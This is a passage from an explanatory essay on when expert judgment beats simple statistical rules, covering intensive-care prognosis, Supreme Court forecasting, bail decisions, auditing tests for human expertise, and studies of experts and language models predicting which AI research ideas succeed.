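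The two researchers trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions didn't match it. A mismatch alone doesn't prove the doctor wrong, because the doctor may have noticed something reassuring that wasn't in the model's data. If so, the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested should have stayed well. But many of them later had heart attacks or other serious heart problems, or died. Doctors also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test.

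A later heart attack shows that the patient was at risk, but it doesn't prove a test would have helped. The patient may have been too frail for treatment, for example. The researchers therefore also compared patients who arrived during shifts when doctors tested a lot with those who arrived during shifts when doctors tested less. Patients don't choose their shift, so the two groups should be alike. This comparison supported the same conclusion.

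### Judgments that change the outcome

An accurate warning can look like a false alarm if it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. More effective treatment therefore makes the warnings appear less accurate. Suppose nurses warn doctors about 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra treatment, and the treatment saves 30 of the 40. The record then shows 10 deaths among 100 warnings, or nine apparent false alarms for every correct one. If another 18 patients die without a warning, the nurses' sensitivity appears to be 36% (10 of 28), although they identified 69% of the patients who would have died without extra treatment (40 of 58).

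An expert's judgment can lead to a decision that changes the outcome later used to score it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for evaluating algorithms that support human decisions, calls these changes "intervention effects". In medicine, for example, each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened under a different one. Tetlock's political experts largely avoided this problem because they answered an anonymous survey that no government acted on.

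A pessimistic judgment can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and most of those who die in hospital do so after doctors and relatives decide to end life support because recovery seems unlikely. The patient's death then appears to confirm the prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imagined 62-year-old, Hans, who dies this way. Ending treatment may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

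In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this might matter. Of 2,391 comatose patients at a Pittsburgh hospital, 620 woke up and went home or to further care, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, such as brain death. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have withheld some treatment. Three or four specialists reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chances of recovery if full treatment had continued.

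| Specialists' estimates | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All put the chance of recovery below 1% | 518 | 36% |
| They disagreed about whether it was at least 1% | 686 | 48% |
| All put it at 1% or more | 227 | 16% |

At least one specialist saw some hope in 913 cases, or 64%. A threshold higher than 1% would make the problem look smaller, because in 86% of the cases every specialist put the chance of recovery below 10%. The study suggests that a modest number of patients might have recovered, but it can't establish how many.

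The specialists' estimates are also hard to check. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no specialist put any of these patients' chances at 25% or less. This is reassuring about the clearest cases, but for the 1,431 deaths, the specialists knew that the patient had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal was common. Replacing their estimates with the assumption that all 1,431 might have recovered would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, which is too wide a range to guide a doctor.

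A better remedy is to score prognoses for patients whom doctors keep treating. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks unless they died. A year later, 33 had recovered well. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of these patients in the first week and found none in 5, a sign that guidelines treat as unfavorable. By day 14, only 1 of 33 still lacked them.

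Combining signs worked better. None of the 16 patients with at least two unfavorable signs by day 14 recovered well. But the study had only 33 good outcomes, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%. The two-sign test also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

Goetze and colleagues had to leave out 39 patients whose treatment ended early, so outcomes are again missing. Those patients had worse test results than even the patients with poor outcomes, so the decisions to end treatment may well have been right. Doctors and families also knew the test results throughout, which could have influenced care after the fourth week. Studies in South Korea and Italy provide stronger support because doctors did not withdraw life support. In those studies, no patient with any recommended pair of unfavorable signs recovered well. *Combination strategy for prognostication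 in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* notes that cultural, legal or religious rules against withdrawal limit the bias from withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who expect a patient to die may still treat that patient less intensively.

Researchers can also separate the person who judges from the people who act. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which an outside doctor makes the prognosis no earlier than 72 hours into the trial and gives no advice about ending life support. The treating team may still act on the prognosis, so this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When less is at stake, researchers can seal the judgments until the outcomes are known, or choose at random which warnings to pass on.

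### Stand-in outcomes

Often nobody can observe the outcome that matters, so researchers use a substitute. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested. An arrest depends on both what the person did and where the police were looking.

Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime. The police arrest half of these reoffenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second, so the arrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. If forecasts are scored against arrests, a 30% forecast for everyone looks far too high in both neighborhoods, even though it matches the true rate of reoffending. Forecasts of 15% and 7.5% look perfectly calibrated, but they wrongly treat people in the first neighborhood as twice as likely to reoffend. Collecting more arrest records would make the estimated arrest rates more precise without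 correcting this error.

The choice of stand-in outcome can change which system ranks highest. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports a comparison of AI systems for reading migrants' chest X-rays. Lunit ranked highest when the outcome was tuberculosis bacteria in a laboratory test, and CAD4TB ranked highest when the outcome was an expert's opinion that the X-ray looked abnormal. Both rankings are correct, but the first is more useful to a clinic that wants to find infectious patients.

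Obermeyer and Mullainathan raise the same question about heart attacks. A hospital database might record raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, or a certain pattern on a heart tracing. A model learns to predict whichever of these the researcher chose, and neither is quite the same as a blocked artery.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of scientific quality because papers also attract citations for having famous authors or belonging to crowded fields. A reviewer who favored well-known names could predict citations well without recognizing good work. Comparing papers from the same field and year, by authors of similar standing, would remove some of that advantage. Researchers could also use a second outcome with different weaknesses, such as whether other scientists can reproduce the result. A reviewer who predicts both outcomes well is more likely to be recognizing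 quality.

A stand-in measure can also be unfair to a judge who has other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a bail judge may care especially about violent crime or racial inequities, so a score based on all crimes could count the judge's deliberate choice as a mistake. They checked each type of crime separately and found that the algorithm could reduce all of them, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities.

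### Luck

Even a well-chosen outcome can go the wrong way by chance. Of two research ideas, the better one may fail because of a programming error or an unlucky sample. Let q be the probability that the truly better option wins and a the probability that the judge picks the truly better option. The judge scores a point if both happen, or if the judge picks the worse option and it wins by luck. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected score is:

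m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, the outcome record is correct 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge will match the record 65% of the time, with both right in 60% of cases and both wrong in 5%. That score makes the judge look only moderately better than guessing. Even a perfect judge would score only 75% against this record.

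Solving for a recovers the judge's true accuracy:

a = (m + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Here, that is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. The denominator is the fraction of the judge's lead over chance that survives the noise. In this case it is half, so a lead of 30 percentage points shrinks to 15. Correcting for the noise doubles the lead again, but it also doubles the margin of error, so a measured score of 65%, give or take 4 points, becomes an accuracy of 80%, give or take 8. At a q of 0.55, the margin of error would grow tenfold, which is why noisy outcomes need much larger samples. At 0.5, the recorded outcome is a coin toss, and no formula can recover the judge's accuracy from it. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) notes a similar limit for measurement errors in general, which is that even someone who knows exactly how often each kind of error occurs can't always work out the true rates.

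To use the formula, researchers need a value for q, which they can estimate by running the same contest twice. If the two runs are independent, they produce the same winner with probability q² + (1 − q)². If pairs of runs agree 62.5% of the time, that implies a q of 0.75. Researchers can't use this method for events that happen only once, such as an election or a patient's illness.

The assumption that the judge and the outcome err independently often fails, because pairs that are easy to judge also tend to have reliable outcomes. Suppose that in half the pairs one option is clearly better. It always wins, and the judge picks it 95% of the time. In the other half the options are nearly equal, the result is a coin toss, and the judge picks the slightly better one 65% of the time. On average, the judge picks the better option with probability a = 0.8, the better option wins with probability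 q = 0.75, and the judge's pick wins 72.5% of the time. Solving for a from that score and q, assuming independent errors, gives 95%, which is the judge's accuracy on the easy pairs alone. Researchers can reduce this error by estimating q separately for close and clear pairs.

Noise matters less when we compare a professional with a simple rule on the same cases. If the errors are independent, noise reduces each one's lead over chance by the same fraction, so the better of the two still has the higher expected score. Luck may explain the low scores of psychologists and admissions officers, but it can't explain why formulas so often beat them on the same people.

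## When does professional judgment beat a simple rule?

Professionals are most likely to beat a simple rule when they know something important that the rule leaves out and have seen enough similar cases to learn what it means. Extra facts alone aren't enough. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, and in most of them the professionals had more facts than the formula, yet they clearly beat it in only 8 of the 136. Researchers have suggested that professionals might also do better when a rare fact makes the rule irrelevant, when their field gives quick feedback, when no good rule exists, or when a recent change has put the rule out of date. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

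### Doctors in intensive care

Intensive-care doctors provide one of the clearest examples of judgment beating a rule. Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors with scoring systems at predicting which critically ill adults would die. The predictions came from the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. In the seven studies that allowed AUC to be calculated, it was 0.85 for the doctors and 0.63 for the scoring systems.

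The doctors' lead looks smaller across all 12 studies. Sinuff and colleagues also used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a method predicts death for a patient who dies, divided by the odds that it does so for a patient who survives. In the seven studies, this ratio was 12.4 for the doctors and 2.3 for the scores. A method that is equally accurate for patients who die and those who survive would have to be right about 78% of the time to reach 12.4 and about 60% to reach 2.3. The doctors' ratio was more than five times the scores' ratio in those seven studies, but only 1.9 times in all 12 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

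Doctors at the bedside can see how a patient responds to the first hours of treatment, which may explain much of their lead. But they also influence who dies. In the journal *Critical Care*, O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which doctors' predictions of death strongly predicted whether staff would later withdraw the patient's ventilator. A score that nobody acts on has no such influence, so some of the doctors' lead may come from self-fulfilling predictions, though the review can't show how much.

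Surgeons don't share this advantage, since risk scores beat them at predicting deaths after operations.

### Lawyers and the Supreme Court

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger and colleagues (2004) found that a statistical model predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions better than legal experts did, even though the experts had far more knowledge to draw on. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), by the same team, gives more detail.

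The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the legal subject, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the side appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The researchers fitted it to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided, which produced a set of decision trees. For example, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree predicted that she would vote to reverse every liberal decision. For conservative decisions, the next split in the tree was by which court had made the decision.

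The 83 experts were law professors and appeals lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted cases in their own field and could read anything they liked. The experts' predictions and the rule's had to be final before oral argument in each case.

The model predicted 75% of the 68 case outcomes correctly, and the experts predicted 59%. But the experts did slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, by 67.9% to 66.7%. They could do better on votes and worse on outcomes because some votes matter more than others. In a 5–4 case, a forecaster who predicts eight votes correctly but misses the deciding one is 89% accurate on votes and still gets the outcome wrong. O'Connor often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's.

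The gap on outcomes also shrinks if we let the experts on each case vote. Their majority was right in 40 of the 68 cases and wrong in 21. The other 7 were ties between two experts. If a third expert had broken those ties with the group's usual accuracy, the majority would have been right 65% of the time. Martin and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

The experts' legal knowledge did help in some fields. In eight cases about the powers of courts, which mostly turned on technical points of procedure, the experts predicted every justice's votes better than the model did (Sherry 2004, *What's Law Got to Do With It?*). They were right about 95% of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes, compared with 12.5% for the model. In one of these cases, all three experts foresaw a unanimous decision to uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The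 model did much better on business and economic regulation, where it was right about 87% of O'Connor's votes, compared with 56% for the experts.

These differences make sense if ideology decides more of the economic cases and legal detail decides more of the procedural ones, though with so few cases in each field they could partly be luck. Large majorities of the experts also said that three of the model's six facts, the court of origin and the two parties' identities, had been unimportant to their predictions. Sherry doubts that the court of origin means anything, because the courts that O'Connor tended to uphold have little in common. If it does have some slight predictive value, a model can detect that from 628 cases, while a lawyer who studies a few leading precedents would miss it.

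More recent contests show the same split between votes and outcomes. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on briefs, lower-court decisions and oral-argument transcripts, and compared it with a website that collects people's predictions.

| Court term | Forecaster | Outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Legal experts | 59% | 68% |
| 2002 | Six-fact model | 75% | 67% |
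| 2024 | Website's crowd | 76% | 80% |
| 2024 | Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |

The Court decides only about 50 to 60 such cases a term, so the new model's lead on outcomes amounts to three or four cases. Language models also seem to share the old model's weakness. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four of them on the 2025 term and found that the models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

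### Broken legs

Meehl's broken-leg example is the best-known argument for letting professionals overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a man's habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight, and we then learn that he broke his leg this morning. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data, but anyone can see that he will probably stay home.

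The Supreme Court model made one mistake that looks like this when it predicted that the Court would uphold a Texas law against gay sex, which the Court struck down in *Lawrence v. Texas*. *Press Room Predictions* (Greenhouse, 2004) calls the forecast a "gaffe" that raised doubts about whether the modeling was worth the effort. But one of the three experts on the case made the same mistake, and a tally of 68 cases counts a glaring error the same as any other.

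A broken leg is a good reason to ignore the formula because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Professionals' reasons for making an exception are often much weaker, such as an applicant's confident manner. The more accurate the rule, the better these reasons need to be. The Supreme Court model was wrong about a quarter of the time. Suppose a lawyer overrides 20 of its predictions in every 100. If the lawyer picks them at random, 15 right answers become wrong and 5 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. To break even, the model has to be wrong in 10 of those 20 cases, twice as many as expected by chance. With a rule that is right 90% of the time, the lawyer would have to find five times as many errors as expected by chance.

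In most of the studies Grove and colleagues reviewed, the professionals had more information than the rule used, so they could have acted on any "broken legs" they noticed (unusual facts that justify overriding the rule). The results suggest that such cases are rare, or that professionals identify them too often.

### Regular fields and quick feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had confidently assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, then learned from the training school's statistics that his assessments were almost worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their field is regular, with signs that predict what happens,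 and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions for everyday weather. They make hundreds of forecasts a year and find out the next day whether it rained. They are less successful with hail, which they have less practice forecasting. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters tend to know the limits of their skill and resist requests to go beyond them. Grove and colleagues left weather out of their review, so their count of wins and losses omits one of the fields that suit professionals best. But forecasters also use computer models, so their success can't be credited to judgment alone.

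Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and so confirmed the hunches.

The two conditions broadly fit the record of where experts do well and where they do badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, admissions officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists because they do some tasks well and others badly. The conditions also help explain why Goldberg's psychologists did poorly, since the questionnaire scores they used were only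 weak signs of a patient's diagnosis.

However, a regular field with clear results is also a good place to build a rule. Kahneman and Klein accept this and conclude that algorithms clearly beat people in two situations. When the signs are weak, people overlook some of them and use the rest inconsistently. When the field is almost perfectly predictable, as with airport trains, people lose because their attention occasionally lapses. Professionals have their best chance between these extremes, mainly if they use signs that nobody has yet put into a rule.

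An expert's advantage over a simple rule can disappear once someone writes down the signs the expert uses. In one of Klein's favorite examples, some nurses in a unit for newborn babies could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific babies and drew up a list of signs, which they then taught to new nurses. Some of the signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The signs on such a list can also go into a points score. But the interviews covered remembered incidents, so they don't show how often the nurses raised false alarms or whether the nurses would beat a score.

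### Missing rules and outdated rules

Sometimes professionals have no good rule to compete with. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call world politics "algorithm-unfriendly" because the facts are hard to put into numbers and good reference classes are hard to find. A reference class is a group of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. To estimate whether a government will survive the year after a failed coup, a forecaster could look at all governments, those in the same region, or those that have survived a coup before. Each group may have a different base rate, and the last may contain very few cases.

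That makes a sophisticated model hard to build, but it doesn't guarantee that experts will beat a crude one. Predicting no change or extending the trend beat most of the individual forecasters in the tournaments Tetlock helped to run. The specialists on nuclear proliferation are an exception. They beat both "no change" and the base rate over 25 years, so Kahneman and Klein went too far in treating long-range political forecasting as practically impossible.

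Statistical models can help even in geopolitical forecasting. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes a system that showed people the models' forecasts and then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to more skilled forecasters. In a competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions, the system was more accurate than a group of people working without the models. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from people forecasting better after seeing the models or from combining the forecasts.

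A good rule can also go out of date. Cowley and colleagues give a formula for the risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery, which makes the problem easy to see:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The score s starts at −2.28. The formula adds 1.27 for women, 0.65 for patients with a history of motion sickness or of nausea after surgery, 0.72 for non-smokers and 0.78 for patients who receive opioids after the operation. The risk is 9% for a patient with none of these factors and 76% for a patient with all four.

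Suppose a hospital switches to an anesthetic that halves every patient's odds of feeling sick. The true risks fall to 5% and 61%, so the formula now overestimates them, although it still ranks patients correctly. Lowering the starting value by 0.69 fixes it completely. If the hospital instead adopts a painkiller that causes no nausea, the 0.78 for opioids is wrong too, and correcting it requires new data. Cowley and colleagues recommend testing a rule in a new setting on at least 100 patients who have the outcome, which means more than 300 operations if 30% of patients feel sick. A nurse who knows about the new drug can allow for it on the first day.

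After conditions change, professionals could have an advantage until the rule is updated, but few studies have measured it. Stiglitz listed changes at the Supreme Court among the reasons forecasting models have struggled, and used only cases since 2010 because older ones might dilute the more relevant evidence. But people can also be slow to adjust. AI experts, for example, kept underestimating progress in their field after it had sped up.

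### Accuracy and added information

A professional can predict less accurately than a rule and still improve the rule's predictions. Suppose a rule gives 100 hospital patients the same 20% risk of readmission, and a doctor flags 50 of them as likely to be readmitted.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If we treat each flag as a prediction that the patient will return, the doctor is right about 60 of the 100 patients (15 flagged patients who returned and 45 unflagged patients who didn't). The rule gives every patient a 20% chance of returning, so someone who relied on it alone would predict that nobody returns and be right about 80. The rule is also perfectly calibrated, because 20 patients returned. But 30% of the flagged patients returned, compared with 10% of the others, so the doctor's flags add information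 that the rule lacks. If the flags were random, a gap this wide in the doctor's favor would occur only about 1% of the time.

Using 30% and 10% instead of 20% for everyone improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15, a small gain that neither the rule nor the doctor could have achieved alone.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a formal test. The assumption to be tested is that the professional adds nothing:

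Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the professional's judgment, and X is the set of facts available to the rule. The formula means that once we know X, the judgment adds no information about the outcome.

To test this, the researchers find pairs of patients with identical facts. For each pair, they toss a coin and swap the doctor's two decisions if it lands heads. They count the errors in the shuffled data, then repeat the process many times. If the doctor has no information beyond X, swapping the decisions shouldn't matter, so the real decisions should produce about as many errors as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors, the doctor must be responding to something outside X.

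The test covered 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors decided whom to admit. The rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were sent home and came back within 30 days.

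| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

With a cut-off of 1 or 2, the score caught almost as many of the patients who needed admission as the doctors did, and it sent more of the others home. But the doctors still passed the test of whether they used information beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because the doctors had admitted both patients. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of a split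 at least as uneven as 42 to 2 in their favor would have been less than one in a billion.

The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score. The result applies to every formula that uses the same nine facts, however complex, but a formula with a tenth fact could still capture everything the doctors knew.

Part of the 42-to-2 split could also have come from admission itself rather than from good judgment. A patient in hospital can easily get urgent treatment, which counts as proof that they needed admission, while an identical patient sent home counts only if they return or die. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that they themselves could see which patients came back. This reduces the problem, but they acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change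 the outcome.

### Who should decide?

Added information is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose the hospital in the readmission example phones every patient whose risk is above 15%. With the rule alone, it would call all 100. If it also used the doctor's flags, it could call only the 50 flagged patients and still reach 15 of the 20 who will return. If the threshold were 50%, the flags would change nothing, because a flag only raises a patient's estimated risk from 20% to 30%. If the doctor overrode the rule and declared that all 50 flagged patients would return, he or she would be treating that 30% risk as a certainty and would be wrong about 35 of them.

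Averaging the two forecasts is a simple way to make a modest adjustment. If the rule's typical error is r, the professional's is e and the correlation between their errors is c, the average has a squared error of:

(r² + e² + 2cre) / 4

Suppose a rule for predicting sales is typically off by 10%. If a manager's errors are unrelated to the rule's, the average of the two forecasts beats the rule alone as long as the manager is typically off by less than about 17%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 13%. So even a manager who is clearly less accurate than the rule can improve the forecast, provided their errors tend to differ from the rule's.

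In 1990, the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch found that combining managers' forecasts of catalog sales and coupon use with those of statistical models worked better than using either alone. They suggested weighting the two equally. In hiring, by contrast, adding a professional's overall impression to a formula usually makes little difference. This is probably because sales managers hear about things a model lacks, such as a change in fashion, while an interviewer's impression contains little that predicts job performance.

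The weight given to human judgment can also vary from case to case. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that an algorithm can't distinguish and check whether people can tell them apart. They found that people could improve the predictions for some groups even where the algorithm was better on average, and that those groups could be identified in advance. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion only for the kinds of cases where one has helped before.

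Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes accept the answer of a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve", which would have been good advice for most of these judges. But the other 10% outperformed the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would have prevented their better decisions.

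Professionals' confidence is an uncertain guide to when to trust them over a rule. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one. But the American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* reports that doctors and nurses who made predictions about 303 intensive-care patients were more accurate when they felt confident. Intensive-care staff often learn within days whether a patient survived, so they have a better chance of learning when to trust their own judgment.

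A professional's track record is better evidence than their confidence that their judgment beats a rule. An organization can ask professionals to write down their own estimate before they see the rule's, and to give a reason for each override. It can later compare both estimates with the outcome. This is easier in a hospital than in a bail court, which can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

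## What happens when experts' choices between two options are checked against results?

Experts who choose between two options often do little better than guessing, even when they largely agree with each other. But in some studies, a group's average judgment is very accurate although most of its members are not. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the experts make the same mistakes. These studies are closer to preference labeling than studies of diagnoses or political forecasts are, because the judges compare options and a test shows which was better.

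### Predicting which research idea works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers to predict the results of experiments in their own field. Each question described a goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and two methods for reaching it. The researchers predicted which method would win on more benchmarks (standard tests). The descriptions left out the methods' scores, which came from published papers. Each pair's scores came from a single paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions.

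The judges were 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs from five topics and had five specialists judge each topic. The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds of them had published on their topic. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%. They could be somewhat better or worse than chance, but they are very unlikely to be right three times out of four on questions like these. The pairs may also have been harder than most. Wen and colleagues call them challenging, and their AI system scored 64.4% on them, compared with 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

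Individual specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time. That sounds like strong agreement, but each specialist's own vote helps to make the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time:

| Split of the five votes | How often coin tosses produce it | Share of voters in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 31% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 63% | 60% |

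The 75.1% figure means two specialists on the same topic gave the same answer for roughly 55% to 63% of the pairs, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The study is therefore better evidence for the task being hard than for experts agreeing on wrong answers.

The scores give no sign that a few skilled specialists were outvoted by the rest. Wen and colleagues took the best specialist on each topic and got a combined score of 60.0%, but they picked these people after seeing how they did on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would score 69% on average. The best specialist's expected score should be somewhat lower, because people who partly agree have more similar scores. Only a second set of questions could show whether some specialists were more skilled, as later tournament years did for the superforecasters.

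### Can a model learn to do it?

Wen and colleagues built their system from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It answered 29 of 45 pairs correctly (64.4%), with a confidence interval from 50% to 77%, which overlaps widely with the specialists' interval. If the system and the specialists made unrelated mistakes, a gap of seven pairs or more would arise by chance about one time in five.

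The system faced a stricter test than the specialists. It answered each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and an inconsistent pair of answers counted as wrong. Random guessing each time would score 25% under this rule, so Wen and colleagues are too harsh on the untrained models when they say that scores of around 50% are no better than random guessing.

A follow-up with far more pairs supports the idea that training helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public benchmark leaderboards. Under the same two-order rule, a small trained model scored 77.1% and GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. Giving inconsistent answers half credit, as for a guess, puts the trained model's ordinary pairwise accuracy between 77% and 85%. It was right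 on 71% of pairs with close results and about 85% of pairs with clearer winners.

That test was not a true forecast, because the training pairs included methods from the same years as the test pairs. The model also did much worse outside its own field, scoring 45.7% on newer results from areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry, about the same as GPT-5. The best version Mule and colleagues trained scored 67.5% on the questions from the 2025 study, below the 77% scored by the system built for those questions. They compared models only with other models, so their results don't show how human experts would do on the larger set.

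### Carrying out the ideas

Published papers are a biased sample of outcomes, because researchers seldom carry out ideas they consider bad, and journals and conferences may never publish the failures. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reduced this bias by recruiting people to carry out randomly assigned ideas. The ideas came from human researchers and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experts had already scored them. Each recruit chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them.

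Forty-three recruits finished, after an average of 103 hours' work each. They ran the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
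| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On the reviewers' scale, a 6 for effectiveness means a noticeable improvement over existing methods on some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means mostly no improvement. The AI ideas lost 1.9 points while the human ideas lost almost none, and this difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The human ideas' small lead at the end could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Someone who chose ideas by their early scores would have favored the AI ideas, with no measurable benefit.

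The early scores also barely predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. Most of the other correlations were close to zero too, and for excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to picking the better of two ideas about 55% of the time. But there were only 24 AI ideas, so the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. Chance differences between reviewers and between experiments also pull such correlations toward zero. The evidence that experts couldn't rank ideas within a group is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they overrated the AI ideas as a group.

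The later scores are also expert opinions, although the reviewers could see the results. This matters least for effectiveness, which reviewers could judge using benchmark scores. For novelty and excitement, the study compares one set of opinions with another. Reviewers also commented on more things the second time, such as poor experimental design and weak comparisons with existing methods. A general rise in standards would lower both groups' scores, so it can't easily explain why effectiveness scores fell only for the AI ideas.

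The recruits spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, which may have put the AI ideas at a slight disadvantage. In six cases, recruits also replaced the human evaluation in the AI's plan with a cheaper automatic one. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six and reached the same conclusion.

The experts' first comments suggest that they made mistakes partly because they scored how good an idea would be if it worked, rather than how likely it was to work. One expert wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A rater comparing two AI outputs could make the same mistake, for example by preferring the program with more features without asking whether it runs.

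Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, apparently as part of the same project, spending about 103 hours on each. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). The confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so this result alone can't rule out guessing.

### When opinion is the answer key

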